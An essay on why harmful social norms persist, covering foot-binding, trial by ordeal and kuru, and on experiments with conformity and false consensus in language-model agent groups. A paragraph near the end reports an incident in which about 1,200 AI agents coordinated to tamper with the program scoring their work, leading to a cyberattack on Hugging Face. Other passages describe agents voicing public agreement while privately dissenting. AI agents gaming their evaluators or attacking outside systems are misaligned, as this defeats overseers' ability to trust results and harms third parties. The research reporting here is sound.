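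Information about what others prefer can make it less risky to be the first to abandon a norm. In a similar experiment, reported in *'Everybody's doing it'* (2020), Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy found that uncertainty about others' preferences was crucial to the survival of bad norms, and that strong social pressure also helped them survive. Andreoni and his co-authors found that most groups gave up the costly norm when something helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. In these games, participants who learned that the others would also gain from a change had good reason to expect them to change too. Outside the laboratory, neighbors who agree in private may go on punishing dissenters to look sincere, so knowing what they prefer may be less reassuring.

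### Cascades toward worse norms

In a threshold model, a new norm can spread whether or not it is better than the old one. In the sociologists' computer model, a norm spreads in a cascade even though 995 of 1,000 people reject it. Foot-binding must also have spread from family to family long before it collapsed.

A norm that keeps people from expressing harmful views can also collapse. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) reports an experiment run in strongly Republican states shortly before the 2016 American presidential election. Participants were offered money to authorize a donation to an anti-immigrant organization. They were less willing to authorize it if they thought others might find out. But those who had first read that Donald Trump was practically certain to win their state were about as willing in public as in private. After the election, the gap between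 public and private choices disappeared even without this information.

The news did little to increase private donations, so it seems to have changed what people were willing to show rather than what they thought. In another experiment, participants treated someone who had publicly expressed a xenophobic view less harshly if the view was popular where that person lived. Together these results suggest how a cascade could develop, because as more people express such views, the views look more popular and become safer for the next person to express. However, the experiments tested these steps separately and did not follow a whole cascade.

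The people who held these views obeyed the old norm in public but rejected it in private. They learned, as the husbands in Riyadh did, that more people agreed with them than they had thought, and this made them bolder. The sudden collapse of a norm that people privately rejected therefore does not show that they are better off without it.

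## Whether long-lived customs must be useful

Punishment can keep a useless custom going, but this does not show that any particular custom was useless. Many anthropologists have assumed that a custom that lasts for centuries must benefit its followers, even if nobody can say how. If they are right, foot-binding and dueling had benefits that later critics missed, and their followers may have had nothing to gain by collectively abandoning them.

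### The argument from survival

The adaptationist argument starts with competition between groups. A group whose customs keep it healthy and united tends to grow, and its neighbors either copy it or lose ground to it. Over many generations, harmful customs should therefore become rare, much as natural selection removes harmful traits from a species. This can happen even if no one understands why a custom works.

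The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a modern version of the argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* recounts his stories of European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country, who usually starved although there was plenty to eat. They were intelligent, but that did not make up for lacking the techniques that local people had inherited.

Henrich gives the example of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, explain that Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of the day making it safe. The steps up to boiling remove the bitterness and most of the poison. The women then let the manioc sit for a few days, which removes the small amount of poison left that could cause goiter or nerve damage in the long run.

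In a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich imagines a mother who drops the steps that seem to do nothing. She has more time for her children and the food isn't bitter, but years or decades later her family falls ill. She could not easily have learned from experience that skipping the steps was harmful, so she would have done better to trust tradition. Henrich concludes that "cultural evolution is often much smarter than we are".

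Mercier and Morin doubt that the last step depends on trust. They asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether leaving the manioc to sit changed the taste. She replied that waiting makes the bread more like sourdough, with a texture people prefer, and takes time but little effort. The women may simply like the result, although Mercier and Morin concede that people could have acquired the taste by following the custom. Waiting protects health either way, but if taste keeps the custom going, taste could just as well have preserved a recipe that left more poison in the bread.

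In *Ordeals* (2012), the economist Peter Leeson defends trial by ordeal, a custom that looks even less sensible. European courts used it to decide difficult criminal cases from the ninth to the thirteenth century. The accused might have to pull a ring out of boiling water or carry a hot iron for nine paces, and a priest inspected the hand three days later. Leeson argues that this worked because people believed God would protect the innocent. Guilty defendants expected to be burned and convicted, so they confessed or settled with their accusers, while innocent ones expected a miracle and accepted the ordeal. The priest could infer that a defendant who accepted was innocent, and let the iron cool before he carried it.

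Partial belief was enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conviction costs a man 10 and settling costs him 4. He thinks there is a chance *b* that the ordeal really is God's judgment, and that otherwise the priest convicts a share *q* of the people who take it, guilty or not. His expected loss from taking it is

10[*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*] if he is guilty, and 10(1 − *b*)*q* if he is innocent.

If *b* is 0.2, only innocent men accept the ordeal as long as the priest convicts between 25 and 50 percent of those who take it. If *b* is more than 0.4, he doesn't need to convict anyone. If *b* is zero, guilty and innocent men expect the same loss, so the priest can't learn anything from their choices.

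Leeson tests the theory on a register of 308 cases from Varad, Hungary, between 1208 and 1235. In 100 of them, the parties settled or the accuser withdrew. Of the 208 people who completed the ordeal of hot iron, 130 passed. Red-hot iron should have burned nearly all of them, so the pass rate is good evidence that priests tampered with the iron.

The figures are weaker evidence that ordeals separated the guilty from the innocent. Priests who wanted to be merciful, as some historians have suggested, would also have acquitted many people. The 78 convictions are also hard to reconcile with Leeson's model, in which only innocent people accept an ordeal. If that was true in Varad, more than a third of the innocent people who went through with it were convicted. If some of the 78 were guilty, the threat of the ordeal had failed to deter them.

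### Edgerton's objection

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton attacked the idea that traditional customs are generally useful. According to a review in Kirkus Reviews, he calls a custom maladaptive if it compromises people's well-being. By that standard, a custom that made a tribe stronger but most of its members miserable would be maladaptive, even though an adaptationist would count it a success because it helped the group survive.

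Edgerton also argues that his colleagues had assumed customs were useful without testing whether they were. His *Traditional Beliefs and Practices* quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that even a bizarre tradition will make "adaptive sense" once we understand it. When Edgerton looked through a more or less random selection of studies of small societies, he found no more than a handful that analyzed the harm done by any custom. The published record therefore can't show how common harmful customs were.

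For example, two anthropologists wrote that belief in witches caused fear and violence among the Navaho but held their society together, because it let people direct their hostility at witches instead of friends and relatives. Edgerton objects that they never considered why the Navaho needed witches for this, when other societies had solved the same problem with less conflict.

The Fore of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives, a custom that undoubtedly harmed them by spreading the disease kuru. Whitfield, Pako and colleagues (2008) explain in *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* that the Fore thought it better for a body to be eaten by people who had loved the dead person than by worms or maggots. The Fore also believed that eating the body helped the dead person's souls reach the land of the ancestors and protected the family from the pollution of a decaying corpse. An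 anthropologist looking for benefits could have found several, including comfort for the mourners and closer ties between families.

Kuru, a fatal brain disease, reached the Fore around 1920. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* gives the hypothesis that the epidemic began when people ate someone who had died of a similar disease that can arise without infection. Women and small children ate the brain, which carried most of the infectious agent. Men and boys over six did not, and adult men accounted for only 2 percent of cases.

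According to *The changing face of kuru*, kuru killed about a quarter of the female population of the South Fore in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Understanding kuru*, Lindenbaum (2008) reports that 63 of 125 men over 21 sampled in one community had no living wife.

The Fore didn't connect the deaths with the custom, because the symptoms appeared some 4 to 20 years after the meal. They avoided eating people who had died of dysentery or leprosy, but considered kuru victims good to eat. They blamed sorcerers for kuru, and at public meetings in 1962 and 1963, local leaders proposed asking the colonial officer to take all the men away for a while to see whether it would stop.

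By then the Fore had stopped eating their dead because missionaries and officials condemned cannibalism. None of them knew that stopping would end the epidemic.

The Fore, like Henrich's imaginary mother, could not trace an illness to its cause years earlier, but their illness came from a meal eaten according to tradition rather than from a skipped step. People who trust tradition will keep a deadly custom as readily as a useful one. Deadly customs may eventually disappear because the groups that follow them survive less well, but those groups suffer first.

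However, kuru does not show that a deadly custom can last for centuries. Lindenbaum estimated that the Fore began eating their dead only around 1890 or 1900, though she notes newer evidence that the custom went back six generations. The custom may have done little physical harm before the disease arrived. The custom and the disease then coexisted for only about 35 years, and *An annotated history of kuru* says the epidemic once threatened the survival of the Fore. If outsiders had not intervened, the custom might have died out with the people who practiced it, as an adaptationist would predict.

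### How harmful customs can last

Competition between groups removes ruinous customs much faster than merely harmful ones. Suppose that in each generation 4 percent of groups without a harmful custom collapse, and that the surviving groups, with and without it, replace all the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. If nobody adopts or drops the custom in any other way, the ratio of groups with it to groups without it changes each generation by a factor of

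(1 − *f*) / 0.96,

where *f* is the chance that a group with the custom collapses. The table shows how long it takes for the share of groups with the custom to fall from 90 to 10 percent, with 25 years to a generation.

| Chance of collapse with the custom | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 209 | about 5,200 |
| 8 percent | 103 | about 2,600 |
| 20 percent | 24 | about 600 |
| 50 percent | 7 | about 170 |

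Foot-binding lasted about a thousand years, or 40 generations. Even a custom that doubled a group's risk of collapse could easily last that long. Competition between groups in a region also can't eliminate a custom they all share.

Harmful customs can also spread because people copy the successful without knowing what made them successful. Suppose leading families start out 5 units richer than others, then adopt an unrelated custom that costs them 1 unit. An observer sees that families with the custom are 4 units richer, copies it and loses 1. Foot-binding spread from the court and dueling was mostly aristocratic, so both could have gained followers this way even if they had never been useful. Once enough people had joined in, anyone who refused would have found it harder to marry or keep a good reputation.

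Finally, a custom may benefit the people who decide whether to keep it. Edgerton asks whether leaders will give up privileges for the good of everyone else, or whether men will do so for the good of women. If a custom benefits each of ten elders by 10 units and harms each of the other ninety people by 2, the group loses 80 overall, but the elders still have good reason to defend it. A pledge among the ninety to abandon the custom would end it only if the elders could not punish them for pledging.

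### What a functional explanation has to show

The political theorist Jon Elster objected to explaining a custom just by pointing to its benefits. A benefit comes after the custom that produces it, so it cannot explain why the custom lasts unless it leads people to continue. Elster demanded that anyone who offers such an explanation show that the custom benefits some group, that the group's members neither intend the benefit nor recognize that the custom produces it, and how the benefit nevertheless causes them to keep the custom. If people keep a custom because they know it helps them, their own choice explains why it lasts.

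In Henrich's account of manioc, the health benefit could help sustain the custom if families who skipped the last step of letting the manioc sit fell ill and had fewer surviving children or imitators. If women let it sit because they like the bread, the custom still benefits their health, but that benefit doesn't help sustain it.

Leeson offers two mechanisms that could have sustained trial by ordeal. In the first, guilty people declined ordeals and most of those who accepted passed, so the results seemed to confirm that God was judging. This explains why people kept believing in ordeals, but it doesn't show that the custom lasted because it convicted the right people. The second mechanism comes closer to showing that, because the owners of bishoprics lost revenue when crime rose and so had a reason to keep their priests honest.

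The way ordeals ended also counts against usefulness as the main explanation for why they lasted. Leading churchmen came to doubt the religious basis for ordeals, and a church council in 1215 forbade priests to bless the water and iron used in them. Baldwin (1961) notes that the council did not expressly forbid secular courts to use ordeals, but that historians generally treat it as the turning point. English courts stopped ordering them in 1219. Any help ordeals gave in identifying criminals was not enough to keep them in use once the clergy withdrew.

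Elster's demand may be too strict in practice. We can have good evidence that a benefit helps sustain a custom before we know how, for example if the custom repeatedly fades when the benefit does. This is stronger evidence than the custom's age.

### Useful to whom, compared with what, and when

People who disagree about whether a custom was useful are often making different comparisons. Three questions settle most of these disputes: who benefited, what the alternative was, and whether the benefit existed when the custom began or only later.

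Whether the custom of detoxifying manioc is useful depends on the alternative. Removing the cyanide is clearly better than eating it. But Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, point out that the Tukanoans mainly grow high-cyanide kinds although safer ones are available. Removing the cyanide takes a quarter of a woman's day, which is hard to justify compared with growing the safer kinds, unless bitter manioc has some other advantage. Wilson and Dufour tested whether it yields more.

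If foot-binding kept girls at profitable handwork, it was useful to their households but not to the girls. When prospective in-laws insisted on bound feet, a family was better off binding its daughters' feet than being the only one to stop, but it might have been just as well off, or better off, if every family had stopped.

Brown (2016), in *Footbinding, Industrialization, and Evolutionary Explanation*, distinguishes the way of organizing society that each generation inherits, such as who does which work, from the shared beliefs it inherits. The two can change at different speeds. Industrialization changed village life at different times in different regions, while a belief about foot-binding persisted even though it no longer matched how people lived.

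Brown compares this to beliefs about widows. Villagers upheld a strict ban on remarriage in principle, but accepted remarriage in practice when young widows needed it for economic reasons. The survival of a belief therefore doesn't show that the custom it supports is still useful, or even that people act on the belief.

If dueling revealed which men deserved trust, it was useful to those men and their lenders as long as lenders had no better way to tell. Once banks could inspect a borrower's accounts, most of that benefit disappeared, so it cannot explain why German officers kept dueling.

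A custom that has lasted for centuries was probably not ruinous in its followers' circumstances, since groups with ruinous customs soon collapse or abandon them. It was probably also hard to give up, perhaps because others would punish anyone who stopped or because nobody could see the harm. A custom can be both survivable and hard to give up without being good for its followers or endorsed by them. Chinese society evidently could survive foot-binding, but the long rule of the Manchus, who did not bind feet, suggests that the society didn't need the custom.

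## Conventions and false consensus among language models

Researchers can run a small society of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, dozens of times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with the history of a norm like foot-binding. They set up copies of a model as separate agents, each with its own instructions and memory, and let them interact. Some of these experiments test whether agents settle on an arbitrary convention, and others test whether agents publicly go along with a norm they oppose in private.

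### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game from the human tipping experiments, with letters as the names. In each game, two of 24 agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its own and its partners' choices from its last five games. The prompt did not mention a group, and agents gained points only by matching their current partner. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent in every game, so agents could not coordinate by picking the first letter.

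For each of the four models tested, groups of agents came to agree on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds for three of the models and longer for the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well, and the favorites differed between models. This was partly because individual agents had preferences. When the list was the whole alphabet, most agents picked A on their first move, and the group always settled on A. But with the ten-letter list, groups of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favored certain letters, even though individual agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

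A game with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. On its first move, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched. The bias appeared among agents that had failed twice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third move, agents were choosing M about 56 percent of the time overall. Agents therefore met M more often and succeeded with it more often, until the whole group used it. A developer who tested only the first moves of single agents would have missed the bias.

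Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can even reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents favored "straight" over "gay" when choosing alone, but groups of six or more favored "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which depended on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

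Flint Ashery and her co-authors also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. In the human experiments, about a quarter of the group was enough. Among the models, the share ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67 percent, and it was larger when the group had settled on the letter it would normally favor. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favored letter even without any of these added agents.

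Both letters had the same payoff, so payoffs can't explain why one convention held and the other collapsed. The tipping point here depended on quirks in how a model responds to its recent history, whereas in the foot-binding example it followed from what families stood to gain or lose.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on who meets whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using choice probabilities taken from four models. In a network where a few agents had many contacts, overturning a typical convention took a minority of 3 percent if its members were the best-connected agents, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they had the fewest contacts.

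### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models' training data probably includes papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have reproduced a result they had learned from such papers. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most models recognized a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that everyone would eventually make the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg also object that when two agents matched, the simulation code made them keep only the matching name, which would make later agreement trivial.

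The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models had recognized a two-player game. When the researchers asked whether the models faced one player or a whole population, every model tested said one player. Two players can keep agreeing by repeating the letter they first matched on, but in a group, different pairs first match on different letters, so agents that rigidly followed this strategy would never all agree. The researchers gave much the same answer about the rule in the code, calling it a standard part of the game.

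Their best argument is that an agent can know the game without knowing which letter should win. No published experiment would lead Llama 3.1 groups to prefer M to Q, or to abandon a letter they had already agreed on. Their claim that a model following a learned script would ignore a committed minority is less convincing, because an agent that had learned only to match its partners would also switch once enough of them used the other letter.

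An independent test found that agreement came partly from shared preferences and partly from interaction. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with twelve small models, ten of which formed conventions. With at least five of the models, agents matched in all of the first twenty games, always on the first name listed. He had shown all the agents the names in the same order. When he shuffled the order for each agent, these groups still settled on the same name as before, but they needed 75 to 129 games instead of about 50. The agents evidently shared a preference for the name itself, but without a common order they also had to learn from one another.

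Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models. Two tipped with a committed minority of 20 percent and five needed 30 percent or more, so none fell in the human range of 21 to 25 percent. These figures are rough because he tested only a few minority sizes.

The data-leakage objection matters when the experiments are used to study people, because an agent that repeats the research literature adds no new evidence about them. But predicting how deployed AI agents will behave doesn't require removing the effects of training, because those agents will have had the same training.

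### Agents told to disagree in private

In the naming game, no agent had a reason to dislike the winning letter. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, Yashwanth YS (2026) tried to create a norm that most agents reject. The study used 100 scenarios, most written by GPT-5.4, in which a group discusses a disputed policy, such as whether a homeowners' association should phase out gas-powered leaf blowers.

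Each discussion had 20 agents. Prompts gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and the other four reasons to support it. The 16 opponents were also told that most others seemed to be in favor, and that their goal was to share their thoughts while fitting in. YS first asked each agent privately for its honest opinion. Then eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of two rounds. He then inserted a message from a dissenter who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Two more rounds followed, with ten speakers in each.

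A program scored the remarks by searching for keywords such as "oppose" and "makes sense". An opponent counted as conforming if the program scored its public remarks as supportive or neutral. YS counted a cascade when public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter spoke.

| Model | Opponents who conformed | The same, without the prompts about fitting in and others' support | Scenarios with a cascade |
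|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 percent | 53 percent | 14 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 percent | 89 percent | 15 percent |
| Qwen3 235B | 82 percent | 69 percent | 26 percent |
| GPT-4o | 87 percent | 66 percent | 48 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 percent | 70 percent | 6 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 percent | 84 percent | 10 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 percent | 52 percent | 9 percent |
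| Kimi-K2.7 | 94 percent | 92 percent | 0 percent |

Revealing the private opposition did not reliably help. In another version, the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80 percent privately opposed the policy. With GPT-4o, cascades then occurred in only 25 percent of scenarios, about half as many as after the plain message. With Llama 3.3, they rose from 9 to 36 percent, and with Kimi there were still none. A vaguer claim that several people privately shared the dissenter's concerns worked better than the poll for both GPT-4o and Llama.

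### What the conformity scores measure

The prompt supplied the agents' private opposition, so the private interviews mainly confirm that the agents followed their instructions. The experiment shows how a model behaves when it is given a view to represent in a social setting that discourages it, but it can't show that language models reject any norm of their own accord.

YS argues that the agents were not just obeying the instruction to fit in, because 52 to 92 percent still conformed when he removed both that instruction and the statement about others' support. But the prompts still contained other pressure. In the leaf-blower scenario, for example, agents were still told that respected neighbors had endorsed the plan and that opposing it could look anti-environmental. DeepSeek's agents also conformed more often after the removal, which is odd if the score measures how far agents yield to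 pressure.

Counting neutral remarks as conforming also makes the rates hard to interpret. If 30 percent of opponents speak against a policy, 40 percent say something neutral and 30 percent praise it, the conformity rate is 70 percent, although fewer than half of those counted as conforming praised the policy. Keyword matching can also misclassify a polite objection. "The goal makes sense, but I worry about the cost" contains one of the phrases YS lists as support and none of the words he lists as opposition, yet it is close to what the leaf-blower opponents were told to think.

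For GPT-4o-mini, human ratings matched the program's 82 percent of the time and gave a higher conformity rate, 70 percent compared with 58. The keywords therefore don't seem to have exaggerated conformity for that model. YS did not make this comparison for the other seven models, all of which had higher conformity rates.

How rare cascades are depends partly on the threshold YS chose. Averaged over the eight models, 16 percent of scenarios had a cascade under his definition, but 35 percent would have had one if a rise of more than 10 points had been enough.

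Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense also requires the agents to think that most others support the policy. YS asked agents from three models to estimate what share of their group privately opposed it. The true share was 80 percent. GPT-4o-mini agents guessed 66 percent on average, and only 15 percent of them guessed less than half, so most recognized that opponents were the majority. Among GPT-4o agents, 58 percent guessed less than half, which fits the strict definition. The reported figures for Kimi contradict each other, with an average guess of 42 percent but almost no agents guessing below 50 percent.

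The study provides little evidence about human groups. YS suggests that simulations with language models will make norms look too stable, because false consensus among people is fragile. That may be right, but no human group held the same discussions, so we do not know how often one dissenter would have changed the outcome among people. Famous cascades such as those of 1989 are a poor guide, because people remember the norms that collapsed better than those that survived a dissenter.

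The agents also faced no consequences for objecting to a leaf-blower rule, whereas a family that stopped binding its daughters' feet risked their chances of marrying. Conformity was slightly higher when a few peers had casually backed a policy than when the highest authority had ordered it. This looks more like a habit of agreeable speech than fear of punishment.

### Agents that form their own answers

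Agents at work usually disagree because they have different information or reach different answers. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) describes a test closer to false consensus. Agents first decide privately. They then see ambiguous public comments from their peers, make a public decision and say what they think the others privately decided. The test also measures whether agents recover once they learn the others' private decisions.

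Agents that already have an answer often keep it when others disagree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compared twelve models with the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, who gave in to a unanimous group's wrong answer about the length of a line 32 percent of the time. The six models that could reliably solve the tasks by themselves gave in 10.4 percent of the time. All the models tended to conform more on harder tasks, which can be sensible because other agents' answers are useful evidence when an agent is unsure.

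But accuracy does not seem to be the only reason models conform. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that separate conforming to be accurate from conforming to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of the six models tested showed both kinds of conformity.

Newer and more capable models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every leading model tested conformed to its peers' answer, mainly when that answer was close to its own. Ten peers often had no more influence than five, so a threshold model would describe these agents poorly.

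An agent that gives in publicly may keep its earlier view. In an example from *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent that had opposed promoting an employee switched to supporting the promotion in public, citing the leadership's enthusiasm, but still opposed it in off-the-record answers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for such views in the internal activity of four models. Between 8 and 90 percent of agents gave in, depending on the model, and those that did could still carry traces of their original premise. The traces were faintest in Llama, the model that gave in most often.

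*Believed but Not Said* (2026) found that the opposite can also happen, with agents in a discussion coming to accept a falsehood privately while rarely endorsing it in public. Someone who read only the discussion would overestimate how many agents still held the correct view.

Silence does practical harm when each agent knows something the others do not. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), agents answered questions that most of them could not have answered alone. They all saw the same search results, and each also had its own documents. In every round, an agent wrote a private answer, published a public one and chose whether to share a document. Discussion helped less when agents withheld their disagreement. The instructions may have encouraged some of this withholding, because asking for separate private and public answers suggests that the two might differ.

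Agents have also coordinated on a large scale outside such experiments. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organized joint projects to tamper with the program that scored their work, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators would have to compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning to learn whether any of them went along despite objections.

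## How feedback between AI and its users could fix values in place

The agents in the naming game learned only from one another, but chatbot models also learn from people, who then read what the models write. Suppose 55 percent of people think adult children should support their aging parents. Developers train a model partly on people's ratings of its answers, so it learns to lean toward that view. Its answers persuade some undecided users, and by the time the developers collect ratings for the next model, 60 percent hold the view. The next model leans further toward it. The developers may take the rise as new evidence of what people value, although their own model caused part of it.

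This feedback dies out if each cycle shifts people's values less than the one before, but if each cycle shifts them more, a value held by a slight majority could become locked in.

### When an echo outweighs the evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition that separates these outcomes. In its model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. Each person measures it every round, with some random error. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people then combine with their own measurements.

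Let *λ*₁ be the AI's trust in each person and *λ*₂ each person's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. The group settles on a falsehood when

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1,

and on the truth otherwise.

The cause is double counting. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. Suppose *N* = 101, so there are 100 people, and each reports a belief backed by one unit of evidence. With trust of 0.1, the AI counts each person's belief as a tenth of a unit, for a total of 10 units. Each person then counts the AI's estimate at a tenth of its weight, which adds one unit. That is as much evidence as each person started with, although nobody has measured anything new. Trust of 0.1 each way is therefore the boundary.

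| Trust each way | Echo of one unit after one trip | After five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 6.2 |

Below the boundary, the echo fades and new measurements gradually correct early errors. Above it, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence each round. The errors of the first few rounds then outweigh everything people measure later, and people become too confident to change their minds.

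A trust threshold of 0.1 seems low, and with a million users it would be only 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. How close a real chatbot comes to the threshold therefore depends on how its training combines people's views, which the model does not specify.

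The final belief may also be very close to the truth, since the mathematical result is only that it will not be exactly right. People's errors are independent in this model, so those of a hundred people mostly cancel out. Lock-in would be more dangerous if people started with the same mistake.

This model assumes there is a true answer, but values may not have one, in which case we can't say that a group has settled on a falsehood. Double counting could still mislead people about how much independent support a value has. A user whose assistant agrees with her about aging parents may take this as a second opinion, when it partly reflects her own. Which value prevails could also depend on which views happened to be common when the feedback loop began. People would sincerely hold that value, not privately reject it.

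### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority drew its beliefs from the group, but the simulated people believed it was an expert and revised their beliefs after hearing from it.

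On every topic, opinions ended up clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case they began in two camps, with an overall average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

The instructions made this outcome likely. They required the authority to pick one of the existing beliefs, and the people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. Nobody received new evidence from outside the group. The simulation shows that the loop can erase disagreement under favorable conditions, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

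The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They used language models to list the concepts in each conversation and to pick out the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with general categories at the top, and counted conversations as diverse if two concepts chosen at random were usually far apart in the tree.

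By this measure, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it may have risen in some cases because people were learning to use the models for more things.

The stronger evidence for a feedback loop comes from the site's switches to new versions of a model. The trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the heaviest users, diversity was lower on all six measures after switches, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

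These results do not show that values are converging. The measure can miss a disagreement entirely, because someone who defends abortion and someone who condemns it both mention abortion. A new version might also change what people talk about because it has different abilities or refuses different requests. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity dropped at the switches between versions. Their data also cannot show that the new versions had learned views that earlier versions had influenced, which the feedback loop requires.

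### People and AI agents in one network

People in this model listen only to the AI, but in reality they also hear from one another. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put people and AI agents in the same network, a square grid of 25 positions. Each position started with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighboring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it to reflect the group's views. Participants did not know whether people or AI agents had written the statements they read.

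The researchers scored each statement 1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. They measured polarization as the variance of these scores, which was close to 1 at the start.

| Participants | Polarization after eight rounds | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 1 |
| Grok agents only | 0.36 on average | 21 |
| Half people, half Grok agents | 0.20 | 1 |

In the mixed network, statements opposing the claim disappeared. This could mean that AI agents help people reach agreement, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for the Grok networks implies that single runs typically fell about 0.3 above or below their average. If the other networks vary as much, one run of each is not enough to tell them apart. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary.

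The task also measured how statements spread, which may differ from how people's own views change. Participants were guessing what a group would accept, and each took part only once. The difference between guessing and giving an opinion mattered even for the AI agents. When the instructions asked for their own opinions, polarization in networks of Grok agents ended at 0.57.

An AI assistant's influence on a group's opinions may depend on whether it takes a position and on how similar the group's members are. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Assistants that agreed or disagreed with users had more influence if they knew the user's profile. Neutral assistants had more influence in groups of similar people, perhaps because these people otherwise heard only their own views repeated.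 Language models played all the people in the discussions, so Grisold and Schneider offer the results as hypotheses to test on real people.

### An assistant that learns who its user used to be

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a danger that does not require everyone to share one AI. Each person has a personal assistant that forms a picture of the user's values and pulls the user toward that picture. Let *V* be the user's values, *M* the assistant's picture of them, and *E* the values that best suit present conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, the rules for each step are

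change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *r*(*V* − *M*).

Here *α* is how strongly the assistant influences the user, *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, and *r* is how fast the assistant updates its picture.

That picture is an average of the user's past values, with recent ones counting most. When conditions keep changing, the user's values move and the picture trails behind them, so the assistant always pulls backward. If conditions change at a steady pace, the user ends up behind them by

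(1 + *α*/*r*)/*w* steps.

The researchers' default settings are 0.1 for both *α* and *r*, and 0.05 for *w*. The table keeps *w* at 0.05.

| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Speed of updating (*r*) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

Any fixed pull therefore slows adaptation, and a faster-learning assistant only reduces the delay. Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that pull less and update faster while a user is adjusting to new conditions. But in the model, the assistant's influence cannot help the user, because the assistant has no information about the world except its user's past. A real assistant could tell its user that conditions had changed.

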